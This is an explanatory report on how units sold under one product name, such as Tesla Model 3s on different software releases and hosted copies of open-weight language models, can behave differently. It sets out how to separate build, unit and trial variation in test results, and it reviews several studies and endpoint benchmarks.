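# Evaluating AI systems sold under one name but running different software: separating, measuring and reporting the differences between units

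## Why units with the same name can behave differently

Companies sell cars, robots and hosted language models under one product name, but individual copies often run different software. Anyone who tests a few copies and reports a result for the whole product assumes that the differences between copies are small, or at least known. That assumption can be wrong even when nothing in the score indicates it.

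In early April 2026, two Tesla Model 3s of model year 2022, both with the onboard computer Tesla calls Hardware 3, could have been running different software because Tesla was still sending out release 2026.8.6 by wireless download. On cars with that computer, the release could leave the rear-view camera image blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator. Tesla learned of the fault from an engineering car on 10 April, halted the rollout that day and began sending a corrected release, 2026.8.6.1, on 11 April. So on 10 April one of the two cars could have had the fault while the other, still waiting for the update, did not. A tester who borrowed both that day without checking the software could easily have blamed the first car's camera.

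The second example is gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) OpenAI has published, so any company can host it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares what hosting companies disclose about the models they serve. Together AI states that it serves gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit number format called MXFP4. Groq serves the model under the same name but does not disclose the precision it uses. The two copies may or may not have the same precision, and a customer has no direct way to check.

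### Units, builds and names

A *unit* is one separately running copy of a product, such as a car, a robot, or one provider's endpoint for a hosted model. An *endpoint* is the network address where a provider's customers access the model. Treating an endpoint as one unit is a simplification, because many servers can serve one address and they do not always run the same software.

A *build* is the exact software a unit runs at a given time, including model weights, system prompt, filters, settings and serving code. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own copy of gpt-oss-120b for comparison. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the source of the weights, the version of the serving software, the number formats for different parts of the model and the code that reads the model's output, as well as the eight graphics processors the copy runs on.

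A hosted model can behave differently at different times under the same name. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) include the time of measurement in their formal definition of a hosted model, along with the provider, model variant and context limit. They measured services over three months and found that several models responded faster at the end than just after launch. A change in speed doesn't prove that the build changed, but it is a reason not to assume that an endpoint stays the same.

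Some model names refer to a *snapshot*, a version of the model that does not change after release. Others are *aliases*, which stay the same while the snapshot behind them changes. Anthropic offers `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` as a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the most recent one. It dropped the date from snapshot names starting with the next generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it looks like an alias. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

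Even a name that always refers to the same weights can cover different builds. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they encoded images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A February entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes new serving code that made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights.

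A *trial* is one run of one test on one unit. A *confound* is a second difference that changes together with the one under study, so the tester can't separate their effects. The tester with the two Model 3s wanted to compare cameras, but the cars also ran different software releases, so the release was a confound.

### The layers at which builds differ

Li and colleagues warn that a provider can keep a model's advertised name while changing the model in many ways, from fine-tuning its weights to rewriting the customer's prompt. Most of the possible changes fall into ten layers.

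- Weights. Groq's release notes describe automatic migration from older Llama models to newer ones, as Abraham and Bucknall report. A customer can ask for one set of weights and get another.
- Quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. A host that rounds 16-bit weights to 4 bits changes the model's probabilities a little. Now and then that tips the choice of a word, and the rest of the answer can go a different way from there.
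- System prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic told the models in Claude Code, its coding tool, to keep final responses under about 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from the change, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who called the same models directly through the programming interface (API) were unaffected.
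- Safety filters. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default to the GPT-5 models it hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own API has no such default filter, so the same request could meet a block on one service and get an answer on the other.
- Routing, the choice of which server handles a request. In August 2025 Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that it had configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.
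- Sampling defaults, which govern how much chance enters the choice of each word. If a customer leaves the "temperature" setting blank, one endpoint might fill in 0.6 and another 1.0, and the second would give more varied answers.
- Context limits, the caps on how much text a model can take in or put out. One of the tests that Artificial Analysis uses has about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of documents per question. An endpoint with a smaller window has to cut some of them or reject the request.
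- Parsers, the code that turns a model's raw text into commands for other software. Artificial Analysis (2026) found gpt-oss-120b endpoints that scored 22% on a tool-calling test where its own copy scored 37%, and it attributes such gaps to differences in how providers parse and format the calls.
- User settings. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed this on 7 April. In between, most users kept the new default, Anthropic reports, so a user who had switched back to high was running a different build from most others.
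- Hardware-dependent code. A misconfiguration in August 2025 affected only those of Anthropic's own servers that used Google's TPU chips. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, by Anthropic's account. Tesla's camera fault belongs here too, since it occurred only on Hardware 3 cars.

Robots have their own versions of these layers. In *Software variability in service robotics*, García, Strüber and colleagues (2022) studied two makers of service robots, one of which sells a robot called TIAGo in many variants. They explain that a configuration file can determine which software components a robot loads, such as its navigation algorithm. They also describe how features that work well alone can clash, a problem that testing each component separately would miss. In a robot that helps a person carry heavy equipment, one component may keep it on the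 person's path while another brakes to avoid collisions, and in some variants the first could override the second.

### What a buyer can see

Tesla's *Important Safety Recall* letter explains that owners can read the software version on the touchscreen, under "Controls" and then "Software". But the camera fault occurred only in cars with both the release and the older computer, so an owner could not have told from the version number alone whether the car had the fault.

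Buyers of hosted models see less. They can see the model name, the price, usually the context limit, and the settings they chose. Some can filter by precision. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, lets customers restrict a request to particular quantisation levels, but its *Provider Routing* lists "unknown" as one of those levels. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model.

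System prompts are mostly hidden, though Anthropic publishes a core prompt for its Claude apps. Its *System prompts* page gives only one version for current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Filters and routing are also hard to inspect from outside. No provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed in its responses which route a request had taken. Buyers generally notice parsers and hardware-dependent code only when they break.

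By default, OpenRouter picks a provider for each request at random, favoring providers that perform better. An evaluator who sends 500 test questions this way may unintentionally test several units and average their results. The evaluator can prevent this by naming one provider and turning off fallbacks.

### A simple model of a test result

A short formula helps to keep these differences apart:

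result = overall mean + build effect + unit effect + trial noise

The overall mean is the average over all the units and builds under study. The build effect is how far a build's average lies above or below that mean, and the unit effect is how far a unit's average does. Trial noise is the remaining variation, which appears when the same unit repeats the same test on the same build.

Suppose an evaluator tests two cars, A and B, twice on each of two software builds and scores each trial out of 100. The numbers are invented, and the noise cancels exactly within each pair of trials, which real noise rarely does.

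| | Build 1 | Build 2 | Average for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 61 and 67 (average 64) | 85 and 83 (average 84) | 74 |
| Unit B | 58 and 54 (average 56) | 73 and 79 (average 76) | 66 |
| Average for the build | 60 | 80 | 70 |

The overall mean is 70. Build 1 has an effect of −10 and Build 2 of +10. Unit A has an effect of +4 and Unit B of −4. The mean and effects for Unit A on Build 1 add up to 70 − 10 + 4 = 64. Its first trial came out at 61, so the noise in that trial was −3.

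Now suppose the evaluator tests each car with the software already installed, Build 1 on Unit A and Build 2 on Unit B. The averages are 64 and 76, so Unit B looks better by 12 points. On the same build it would score 8 points lower than Unit A, but its newer software adds 20. If the builds were swapped, Unit A would lead by 28 points. Neither 12 nor 28 is the effect of the build or the effect of the unit, and no number of extra trials on the same two pairings would separate those effects. A track study of three Tesla Model 3s that ran different software raises this problem.

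The formula assumes that a build shifts every unit by the same amount, as in the table, where Build 2 adds 20 points to both cars. But Tesla's release 2026.8.6 blanked the camera on Hardware 3 cars only. When a build affects units differently, the formula needs one more term, for the particular pairing of build and unit.

### Three variances and one average

Variance, a standard measure of spread, is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of values. The table contains three different variances.

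*Within-unit variance* is how much results differ when the same unit repeats the same test on the same build. For the four pairs of trials it is 18, 2, 8 and 18, or 11.5 on average. *Between-unit variance* is how much units' true average results differ when they run the same build. It is 32 if the averages in the table are the true ones. *Between-build variance* is how much the same unit's true average result differs between builds. It is 200, so most of the spread in this invented example comes from software.

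More trials help only with the first of these. Artificial Analysis raised the number of repeats on its long-document test from 10 to 25, which narrowed the margin of error on each endpoint's score. The extra repeats give a better estimate for that endpoint on that date, but no information about untested endpoints.

An overall score of 70 doesn't show these differences. In one fleet, every car might average 70 but vary by 15 points from run to run. In another, each car's score might barely change between runs, but half the cars run a build that scores 60 and half run one that scores 80. In a third, nine cars in ten might score 75 while the tenth has a damaged sensor and scores 25. All three fleets average 70, but the second needs a software update, while the third needs its damaged sensors repaired.

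Developers with full access to their own systems can also mistake one kind of variation for another. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three separate changes, each of which reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like broad, inconsistent decline, and at first the company had trouble distinguishing reports of these differences between builds from normal variation in user feedback. In the routing fault of 2025, Anthropic says, a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to get that server again on follow-up requests. An evaluator who ran every repeat in one such session could have found very little noise and a consistently wrong answer.

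### The questions an evaluator has to answer

The order of these matters, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. What is each unit running? Without a record of the builds, the columns of the table have no headings.
2. What causes the difference between two results: the build, the unit or chance? Answering this takes a test plan that does not change the build and the unit together.
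3. How many units does the test need, and how many trials on each? That depends on which of the three variances is large.
4. Which units and builds do the results cover, beyond the ones on the test track or behind the tested endpoints?
5. What must the report say, so that a reader can tell a steady 70 from a mixture of 60s and 80s?

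## Three Tesla Model 3s with different software

For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020), Bauchwitz and Cummings of Duke University rented three 2018 Tesla Model 3s in March 2020 and ran the same four tests on each. They wanted to know how much cars of the same model and year differ from each other, and how much a single car differs from run to run. None of the test protocols they had looked at, from regulators and insurers in the US, Europe and Korea, covered how to choose cars so that such differences would show up.

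One of the three cars drove far worse than the other two. It also differed in software, chip and drivetrain, so the study can't show why. The results are for software from early 2020, so they are a poor guide to how a Model 3 drives now, but they are still a useful example of a test that changed the unit and the build together.

### The four tests

The cars belonged to private owners in North Carolina, who rented them out through a car-sharing service. One person drove every run, in daylight, and each car made ten runs of each test. Three of the tests used Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

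The highway test covered 5.2 miles of Interstate 540 at 70 mph on Autopilot. In each cycle, the driver kept his hands off the wheel until an alert appeared on the screen, turned the wheel slightly until the alert cleared, and let go again. A cycle was a success if Autopilot then carried on, a shutoff if Autopilot handed control back to the driver, and a failure if the car did something unsafe, such as running onto the rumble strip.

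The other tests took place on a closed track. In the lane-shift test, the car drove on Autopilot at 25 mph toward imitation roadworks. A yellow line led from the right-hand lane into the middle one, and seven traffic cones blocked the right-hand lane beyond the line. Autopilot was not meant for construction sites, so the researchers expected every car to sound an alarm immediately and steer clear of the cones.

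In the lane-departure test, the driver drove at 35 mph using only cruise control and nudged the wheel so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road. All three cars had Tesla's emergency lane-departure feature turned on, which should have steered them back.

In the curve test, the driver engaged Autopilot at 35 mph on a straight section with painted lanes. The lane markings then ended, and the track went into two sharp bends. The driver ignored every alert until the car stopped by itself.

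| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: cycles that ended in failure | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Highway: cycles that ended in a shutoff | 1 of 62 | 1 of 23 | 3 of 64 |
| Lane shift: runs in which the car did not steer around the cones | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lane shift: runs with an alarm | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lane departure: runs with neither alarm nor steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
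| Curve: first alert about 120 feet into the bends | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Curve: first alert about 670 feet in | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Curve: first alert about 1,250 feet in | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Car 3 has only eight lane-departure runs because the researchers discarded two in which the nudge was too weak to take the car out of its lane.

### How the cars behaved

Car 2's highway record is worse than its 7 failures in 23 cycles suggest. After a failure, the driver left Autopilot off for the rest of the run, so failures cut short seven of the car's ten runs, and a shutoff cut short an eighth. If the other two runs had about six cycles each, like those of the other cars, the eight shortened runs averaged fewer than one and a half cycles. This fits the researchers' report that the car started bouncing from side to side in its lane almost as soon as the driver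 engaged Autopilot.

In the lane-shift test, Car 2 headed for the cones in all ten runs and sounded no alarm in seven of them. Cars 1 and 3 steered clear of the cones in all 20 of their runs but sounded an alarm in only 13. Bauchwitz and Cummings couldn't tell whether those two cars were reacting to the cones or following the yellow line.

All three cars did badly in the lane-departure test. In half of the 28 runs, the car didn't respond. In a quarter it sounded an alarm and steered back, and in another quarter it sounded an alarm but didn't steer. The differences between the cars are small enough to be due to chance.

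The curve test gave the oddest pattern, with every first alert falling in one of three separate zones. In ten of the 30 runs, a car followed the unmarked, winding track for 1,250 feet, or about 24 seconds at 35 mph, before first alerting the driver. Car 2, running one software build on one afternoon, gave five of its first alerts in the earliest zone and five in the latest.

This is within-unit variance, the part of the study least undermined by the software differences between cars. Car 2 differed from the others, but its release did not change between its runs on the track. Car 1's release also stayed the same during the lane-departure test, where the car responded to seven drifts out of ten and ignored three. The light changed over a session, so some of this variation may have an outside cause, but a tester who made a single run could have seen either result.

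The time between alerts hardly varied. On the curve, the second alert came 10 seconds after the first and the third came 5 seconds later, as Tesla's documentation specified, except in one run where Car 2 skipped the second alert. The standard deviation of the 10-second stage was about 0.1 seconds across all the cars. All 30 curve runs ended in a safe stop without help from the driver.

On the highway, the median time between hands-on-wheel alerts was also nearly the same in each car, at 31.7, 31.2 and 31.8 seconds. Tesla's documentation implies about 25 seconds at that speed. Comparing the cars only with each other can't reveal this discrepancy.

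The consistent results mostly concerned timing, and a test of the alert timer alone would have shown almost no difference between the three cars. The inconsistent results, such as whether a car detected that it was leaving its lane, depended on how the software interpreted the road.

### What else differed between the cars

The researchers list most of the differences themselves. The software releases below are those given in their section on limitations.

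| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, highway test | 2020.8.1 | 2020.12 | 2020.4.1 |
| Release, track tests | 2020.4.1 | 2020.12 | 2020.4.1 |
| Computer | standard Autopilot | "full self-driving" chip | standard Autopilot |
| Driven axles | one | two | one |
| Acceleration mode | chill | sport | standard |
| Track day | 4 pm, 63°F, fair | 1 pm, 63°F, mostly cloudy | 1 pm, 84°F, fair |

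Car 2 had also been on a fast charger immediately before the highway test and about an hour before the track tests. Its owner said that on earlier software he had noticed similar trouble with Autopilot in the first hour or two after fast charging, and that the trouble had gradually gone away.

Car 2 differed from both other cars in four ways: it ran release 2020.12, had the newer chip, had all-wheel drive and was in sport mode. Any of these differences could have produced the same table of results, as could a physical fault in that car, such as a badly aligned camera. No car took the same test on two releases, so there is no before-and-after comparison. Car 1 changed releases between the highway and the track, but the test changed at the same time. The study therefore measures only the sum of the build effect and the unit effect for each car.

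The evidence does make some explanations more likely than others.

The new release is an obvious possible cause of Car 2's behavior. The car had received it the evening before testing began, and updates can break things that used to work. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examines five updates to simulated cruise-control and lane-keeping software, which can combine into 11 new configurations. After an update, the software fails some tests that the original version passes. Checking for this is slow because the full set of 224 tests takes 59 hours of simulation for each configuration. Since the controllers are simulated, the study shows only that an update could have caused Car 2's behavior.

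The owner recalled similar trouble on earlier versions, which suggests that the release was not the whole explanation. His account also fits the highway test, where Car 2 improved slightly as the runs went on. But it is one person's recollection, and nobody has shown how charging would disturb the steering. Bauchwitz and Cummings leave the question for later research, which seems right.

The researchers point out that the newer chip should, if anything, have helped. It could still have contributed to the problem, because a release can work properly on one chip and be faulty on another, as happened with the rear-camera fault of 2026. If that happened here, the cause would be the combination of the release and the chip.

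On the curve, the sky was brighter in the runs where the first alert came early (178 out of 255, against 163 in the other runs), a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. But only Car 2 ever gave an early alert, and each car was tested on a different day, so brightness, like everything else, changed with the car. The brightness measurement is also rough, because the researchers' camera adjusted its exposure automatically, which hid some of the variation.

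The cleanest comparison is between Cars 1 and 3, which ran the same release on the track and had the same type of computer. In the lane-shift test, Car 3 sounded its alarm about 10 feet further on than Car 1, and each car's alarm point varied so little that chance is a poor explanation. Because the release number was the same, the gap must have come from something else, whether the cars themselves, the acceleration mode or the conditions on the day. The two cars also differed on the curve and in the lane-departure test, but gaps of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in three.

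### Whether the cause matters

Bauchwitz and Cummings reply that the differences are "noteworthy, regardless of the root cause", because vehicle certification does not account for variation between individual cars of the same type.

For some purposes, the cause of the differences between the cars doesn't matter. Anyone who rented Car 2 that week got a car that steered towards traffic cones, whether the software or a camera was to blame. A regulator who approves a model after testing one car is relying on the other cars being similar, and the study found three cars that weren't.

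The right remedy depends on the cause. If release 2020.12 was at fault, every car running it might have had the problem, and the remedy was a new release. If Car 2 had a misaligned camera, only that car needed repair. If charging was the cause, drivers would be advised to leave Autopilot off for a while after a charging stop.

The researchers' conclusions also go further than their reply. The researchers claim that rapid software development of the kind used for smartphones likely causes "significant problems in safety-critical systems", and they call for a fresh look at wireless updates, which may be good advice. The study can't support the causal claim, because it has only one erratic car on the newest release, and an owner remembers similar behavior from before the update.

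### Errors in the printed report

Several numbers in the report don't agree with each other, and one of these disagreements affects the argument about the cause.

The limitations section and a table in the appendix both list three tests on software release 2020.4.1, two on 2020.12 and one on 2020.8.1, but they assign these releases to different cars. According to the row labels in the appendix, Car 2 ran its highway test on 2020.4.1, the same release as Car 1, and Car 3 ran on 2020.12. If those labels are right, a difference in release couldn't explain why Car 2 hit rumble strips and Car 1 didn't, and Car 3 would have completed 64 cycles without a failure on the suspected release.

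The limitations section is more believable than the appendix table, which has visible mistakes, such as a row labeled both "Highway 2" and "Track". It also fits the remark that Car 2's update arrived the evening before testing began. Still, anyone who cites this study as evidence about release 2020.12 is relying on a guess about which part of the report is correct.

The statistical analysis also has problems. Bauchwitz and Cummings used a chi-squared test to check whether the cars differed. The test compares each observed count with the count expected if all the cars were alike. For each cell of the table, it squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the expected count. It then adds up the results, and a larger total is stronger evidence that the cars differed.

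The report gives a chi-squared statistic of 130.0 for the lane-shift table, but the correct value is 30. There were ten failures in 30 runs, so if the cars were identical, each would be expected to have about 3.33 failures and 6.67 successes. Car 2 had all ten failures, which contributes 6.67² / 3.33 = 13.33, and no successes, which contributes another 6.67. Cars 1 and 3 each contribute 3.33 + 1.67 = 5, bringing the total to 30. This is also the maximum, because the statistic for a table with two outcomes can't exceed the number of runs.

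| Test | Printed value | Value from the printed counts |
|---|---|---|
| Highway outcomes | 52.7 | 41.5 |
| Lane shift, steering around the cones | 130.0 | 30.0 |
| Lane shift, alarm or no alarm | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Lane departure outcomes | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| Curve, zone of first alert | 22.4 | 21.0 |

Under each correction, the cars still differ clearly on the highway, at the cones and on the curve, but not in the other two rows. If ten failures fell at random among the 30 lane-shift runs, all ten would belong to the same car about once in ten million tries.

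The report also contains smaller errors. The text puts the center of the middle zone on the curve at 637 feet, but the distances in the appendix average 673, so two digits were probably swapped. The text also says that the cars steered back in 21% of lane-departure runs and only sounded an alarm in another 30%, but the counts give 25% for each. The table of these results has the wrong column headings, so it is unclear which car produced which result. Only the runs with no response can be matched to cars with confidence, because the report repeats their percentages elsewhere.

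The use of a chi-squared test is a more serious weakness than the arithmetic, because the test assumes that every observation is independent. The highway figure is calculated as if all 149 cycles were independent, but they came from 30 runs in three cars, and each car did all its highway runs on a single day. If a misaligned camera made Car 2 swerve, its seven failures were repeated observations of one problem. Car 2's slight improvement over the day also suggests that its runs were not independent.

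Counting whole runs is more cautious. Seven of Car 2's ten highway runs ended in failure, compared with none of the other two cars' 20. If the failures were distributed at random among the 30 runs, all seven would fall on any one car about once in 5,700 tries, so there is strong evidence that Car 2 behaved differently that day. The evidence about Model 3s in general is much weaker because the sample is only three cars, one of them erratic.

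### Later tests with the same gap

The 2020 tests led to two journal papers in 2022. *Safety Implications of Variability in Autonomous Driving Assist Performance* appeared in the IEEE's journal on intelligent transportation systems, and *Individual Differences Dominate Variation in ADAS Takeover Alert Behavior* appeared in *Transportation Research Record* (ADAS means advanced driver-assistance systems). The "individual differences" in the second title are best read as differences between the cars as rented, including their software.

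Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022), in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, built on both papers with a larger study. In the summer of 2021 they rented six cars from model year 2021, three each of two models they call Model A and Model B. In one test, each car drove at 40 mph towards an inflatable dummy crossing the road. They timed the crossing so that the dummy would just get out of the way even if the car didn't brake.

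The Model A cars didn't react to the dummy in any of their 120 runs. The Model B cars displayed it on the screen in 122 of 123 runs. Cars B1 and B2 braked nearly every time, but B3 braked in just over half of its 41 runs. B3 also displayed the dummy much later, at an average distance of 104 feet when the lane markings were good, compared with 193 and 201 feet for the other two.

This looks a lot like Car 2, and the highway results extend the similarity. All three Model B cars alerted drivers to put their hands on the wheel about every 34 seconds on the highway, with very little variation, so an evaluator who timed those alerts would not have picked out B3. B1 stood out there instead, because its alerts came with the sun in a different part of the camera's view. Cummings and colleagues suggest that one or more cameras may have been out of calibration. *Driver Alerting in ADAS-Equipped Cars*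 (Cummings and Bauchwitz, 2023), a conference paper on the highway part of this research, also reports inconsistencies between cars of the same model.

More cars and more runs make the pattern more convincing, but the explanation is harder to check than in 2020 because the report gives no software version for any of the six cars. B3 may have had a badly calibrated camera or an older release, and a reader can't even tell whether the two differences occurred together.

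The same problem turned up in 2026, in an informal test by the YouTuber TechGeek Tesla. Stumpf's *How Much Quicker Is The Newest Version Of Tesla FSD?* describes three Teslas driving at 23 mph towards a dummy that a pulley yanked into the road. The cars ran different versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software. A car with Hardware 3 and FSD version 12.6.4 took 1.065 seconds to react, another Hardware 3 car with the newer v14 Lite took 0.675 seconds, and a car with the newer Hardware 4 and version 14.3.4 took 0.450 seconds.

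The first two cars had the same type of computer, which makes this a better comparison than most from 2020. Stumpf attributes the 0.39-second gap between them to the software, and a newer version may well react faster. But each version ran on only one car, and the article gives a single time for each and no measure of how much the times varied. Running both versions on the same car would have been far more informative.

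### Consistent warnings in five other Model 3s

Harrington and Nagarajan (2025), in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, found by contrast that forward collision warnings were consistent and repeatable across all their tests and software versions. They ran 148 tests over four calendar years on five Model 3s of model years 2018 to 2020. They drove towards stationary vehicles and vehicle-shaped targets at 35 to 80 mph, by day and by night, and measured when the car warned the driver and when it braked by itself. The tests span a major change in how the system works, because Tesla switched to detecting objects with cameras alone in 2022.

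This doesn't contradict the 2020 study, because the two studies tested different functions. Harrington and Nagarajan examined the warning for a stopped vehicle straight ahead. Bauchwitz and Cummings examined lane keeping on a highway, steering around cones, recovery from a drift and requests for the driver to take over. A software update or a fault in one car can change one of these functions without affecting the others. Car 2, for example, couldn't stay in its lane but followed its 10-second and 5-second alert stages with a single lapse.

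Confounding was also less of a problem for the 2025 study. It too compared different cars with different software, but a consistent result is much less vulnerable to a confound than a difference is. If five cars on several releases all give a warning at about the same point, then neither the car nor the release can have mattered much for that warning, unless their effects happened to cancel out, as with a better release on a worse car. That becomes less likely with every further combination that gives the same result.

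Five cars could still miss a fault as rare as Car 2's may have been. The finding of consistency applies only to warnings. For automatic braking, Harrington and Nagarajan report peak decelerations above 1 g, which is hard braking, in the tests where it engaged. A driver would also need to know how often it engages.

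## How far hosted copies of one model differ

The Tesla studies compared three to six cars at a time, because cars cost money to rent and take days to test. Hosted language models are easier to compare because an evaluator can send the same questions to every company that serves a model. If the weights are public, the evaluator can also compare the hosts with a *reference deployment*, a copy the evaluator runs on a known build.

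Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 endpoints, which serve six open-weight models, with reference deployments of the same models. Between 8 October and 4 November 2026, 24 of the endpoints scored statistically below their reference.

### How the index works

Each endpoint takes three tests. BFCL-500 has 500 tasks that require the model to call tools (send commands to other software) and runs three times. HLE-250 has 250 hard academic questions and runs ten times. AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions on long documents and runs 25 times. All three overweight the harder questions from the benchmarks they draw on.

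For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's average score by the reference's, then averages the three ratios to get the index. One endpoint for Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta, scored 49.9% on the tool test, which is 84.4% of the reference's 59.1%. If the endpoint had matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would have been (84.4 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 94.8.

Artificial Analysis calculates a 95% confidence interval for each index from the variation between repeats. The usual formula for the margin on one test is t × s / √n, where n is the number of repeats and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The multiplier t falls as the number of repeats rises, from 4.30 for three repeats to 2.26 for ten and 2.06 for 25. The margin for the whole index also includes the uncertainty in the reference's own score.

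Under this formula, going from 10 repeats to 25 should shrink the margin by about 42%. On the long-document test, the average margin shrank by 45%, from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points, so the formula describes the noise well. The average margin on the whole index is about ±4.3 points. Artificial Analysis counts an endpoint as below the reference if its entire interval lies under 100.

| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Lowest index | Highest index |
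|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5 | 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 | 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 | 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 | 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 | 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 | 99.9 |

Someone who wants DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could reasonably choose a host on price alone, but choosing the wrong host for GLM-5.3 could reduce its accuracy on these tests by a third.

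### Whether chance could explain it

An endpoint that matches the reference still has a 2.5% chance of being flagged as low. If all 103 endpoints matched, about two or three would be flagged as low by chance, and another two or three as high. Instead, 24 were flagged as low and none as high, so most of the low scores must reflect real differences from the reference.

The results aren't independent, though, because all the endpoints for one model share the same reference. If the reference scored high by chance, every host of that model would look slightly worse than it is. This may have happened with GLM-5.3, whose reference beat all 26 hosts. If the 16 hosts that Artificial Analysis rates as in line were exactly as good as the reference, the reference would still score highest of those 17 copies about one time in 17, which isn't very unusual in a set of six models. It's also possible that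 every commercial host really does lose a point or so. A two-point shift in the reference could change the ratings of borderline hosts, but not of those below 80.

The confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of questions. They come from asking the same questions again, so they show how much the score would vary if Artificial Analysis repeated the same test. A different set of 25 long-document questions might give a different gap. An easier set would raise the scores of both the endpoint and the reference, so part of the effect cancels out, but the effect of a fault that appears only on certain kinds of question doesn't. Artificial Analysis picked its subsets partly because they separate good endpoints from bad ones, so the gaps are probably larger than a customer with short, simple requests would see.

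The strongest reason to believe the result is that most of the low scores have a visible cause.

### Truncated output and shortened reasoning

Output caps lower scores the most. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and if the host cuts the text off too early, there is no answer to grade. On HLE-250, the GLM-5.3 reference scored 63.6%, an endpoint with a cap of 32,000 tokens scored 24.8%, and one with a cap of 16,384 tokens scored 7.6%. The last score is 12% of the reference, which would lower the index to 71 even with perfect ratios on the other two tests. A single setting can therefore account for most of the gap between the best and worst hosts of GLM-5.3.

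Some hosts cap response length in ways the customer can't see. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, describes tests of several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some hosts cut responses off below their advertised limit, even when the customer requested more. Others returned empty or incomplete answers without reaching any limit.

The Decoder describes an Epoch AI chart in which the accuracy of the model GLM-4.6 ranges from around 80% at the best hosts to below 40% at the worst. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers, even when the host had refused them because of too much traffic. A score of 40% therefore reflects what a customer gets but is a poor measure of how well the model reasons when it does answer.

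A host can also lose accuracy without cutting anything off. Two endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested settings. Artificial Analysis reports that they scored 48.4% and 48.6% on HLE-250, compared with 55.4% for the reference.

### Tool-call parsing

Tool calls break easily because they depend on exact formatting. Both of the low-scoring Muse Spark Open endpoints returned booking IDs and similar values as numbers when the tool expected text. They scored within two points of the reference on the other tests, so an evaluator who tested only reasoning and long documents would have missed the problem.

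The best-documented case is Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the model on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, and sent it a standard set of 4,000 requests. The vLLM copy made 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 for Moonshot AI's own service on the same set.

The engineer traced this to three faults. vLLM discarded a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model often just continued the conversation in plain text. It also converted empty messages into a list, which showed up as stray code in the prompt. Its parser threw away some valid calls because their ID numbers differed slightly from the expected format. After the fixes, the same weights produced 1,007 successful calls. Most of the remaining failures were calls that failed validation, for example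 because the model tried to use a tool not offered in the request. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with an extra component that restricts the model to the permitted tools.

The 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which compares other hosts with the company's own service. In November 2025, five outside hosts of the September version of Kimi K2 formatted every call correctly. Four others formatted between 72% and 73% correctly, close to the 76% of unmodified vLLM and the 73% of SGLang, a similar program. The most likely explanation is that these four hosts ran ordinary open-source software without the extra component. If so, all four results come from the same fault.

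The verifier also measures whether a host's copy calls tools on the same requests as the official service. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the host's calls that the official service also made and the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. Because the model's output is partly random, the official service scores only about 84% when compared with itself, and Moonshot AI accepts any score above 80%. Groq scored 70% and Nebius 51%.

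On a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the official service called tools in 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, while a host named Chutes called them in 3,657. Moonshot AI competes with these hosts and has an interest in showing that its own service is best, but it has published half of the requests so others can check its results.

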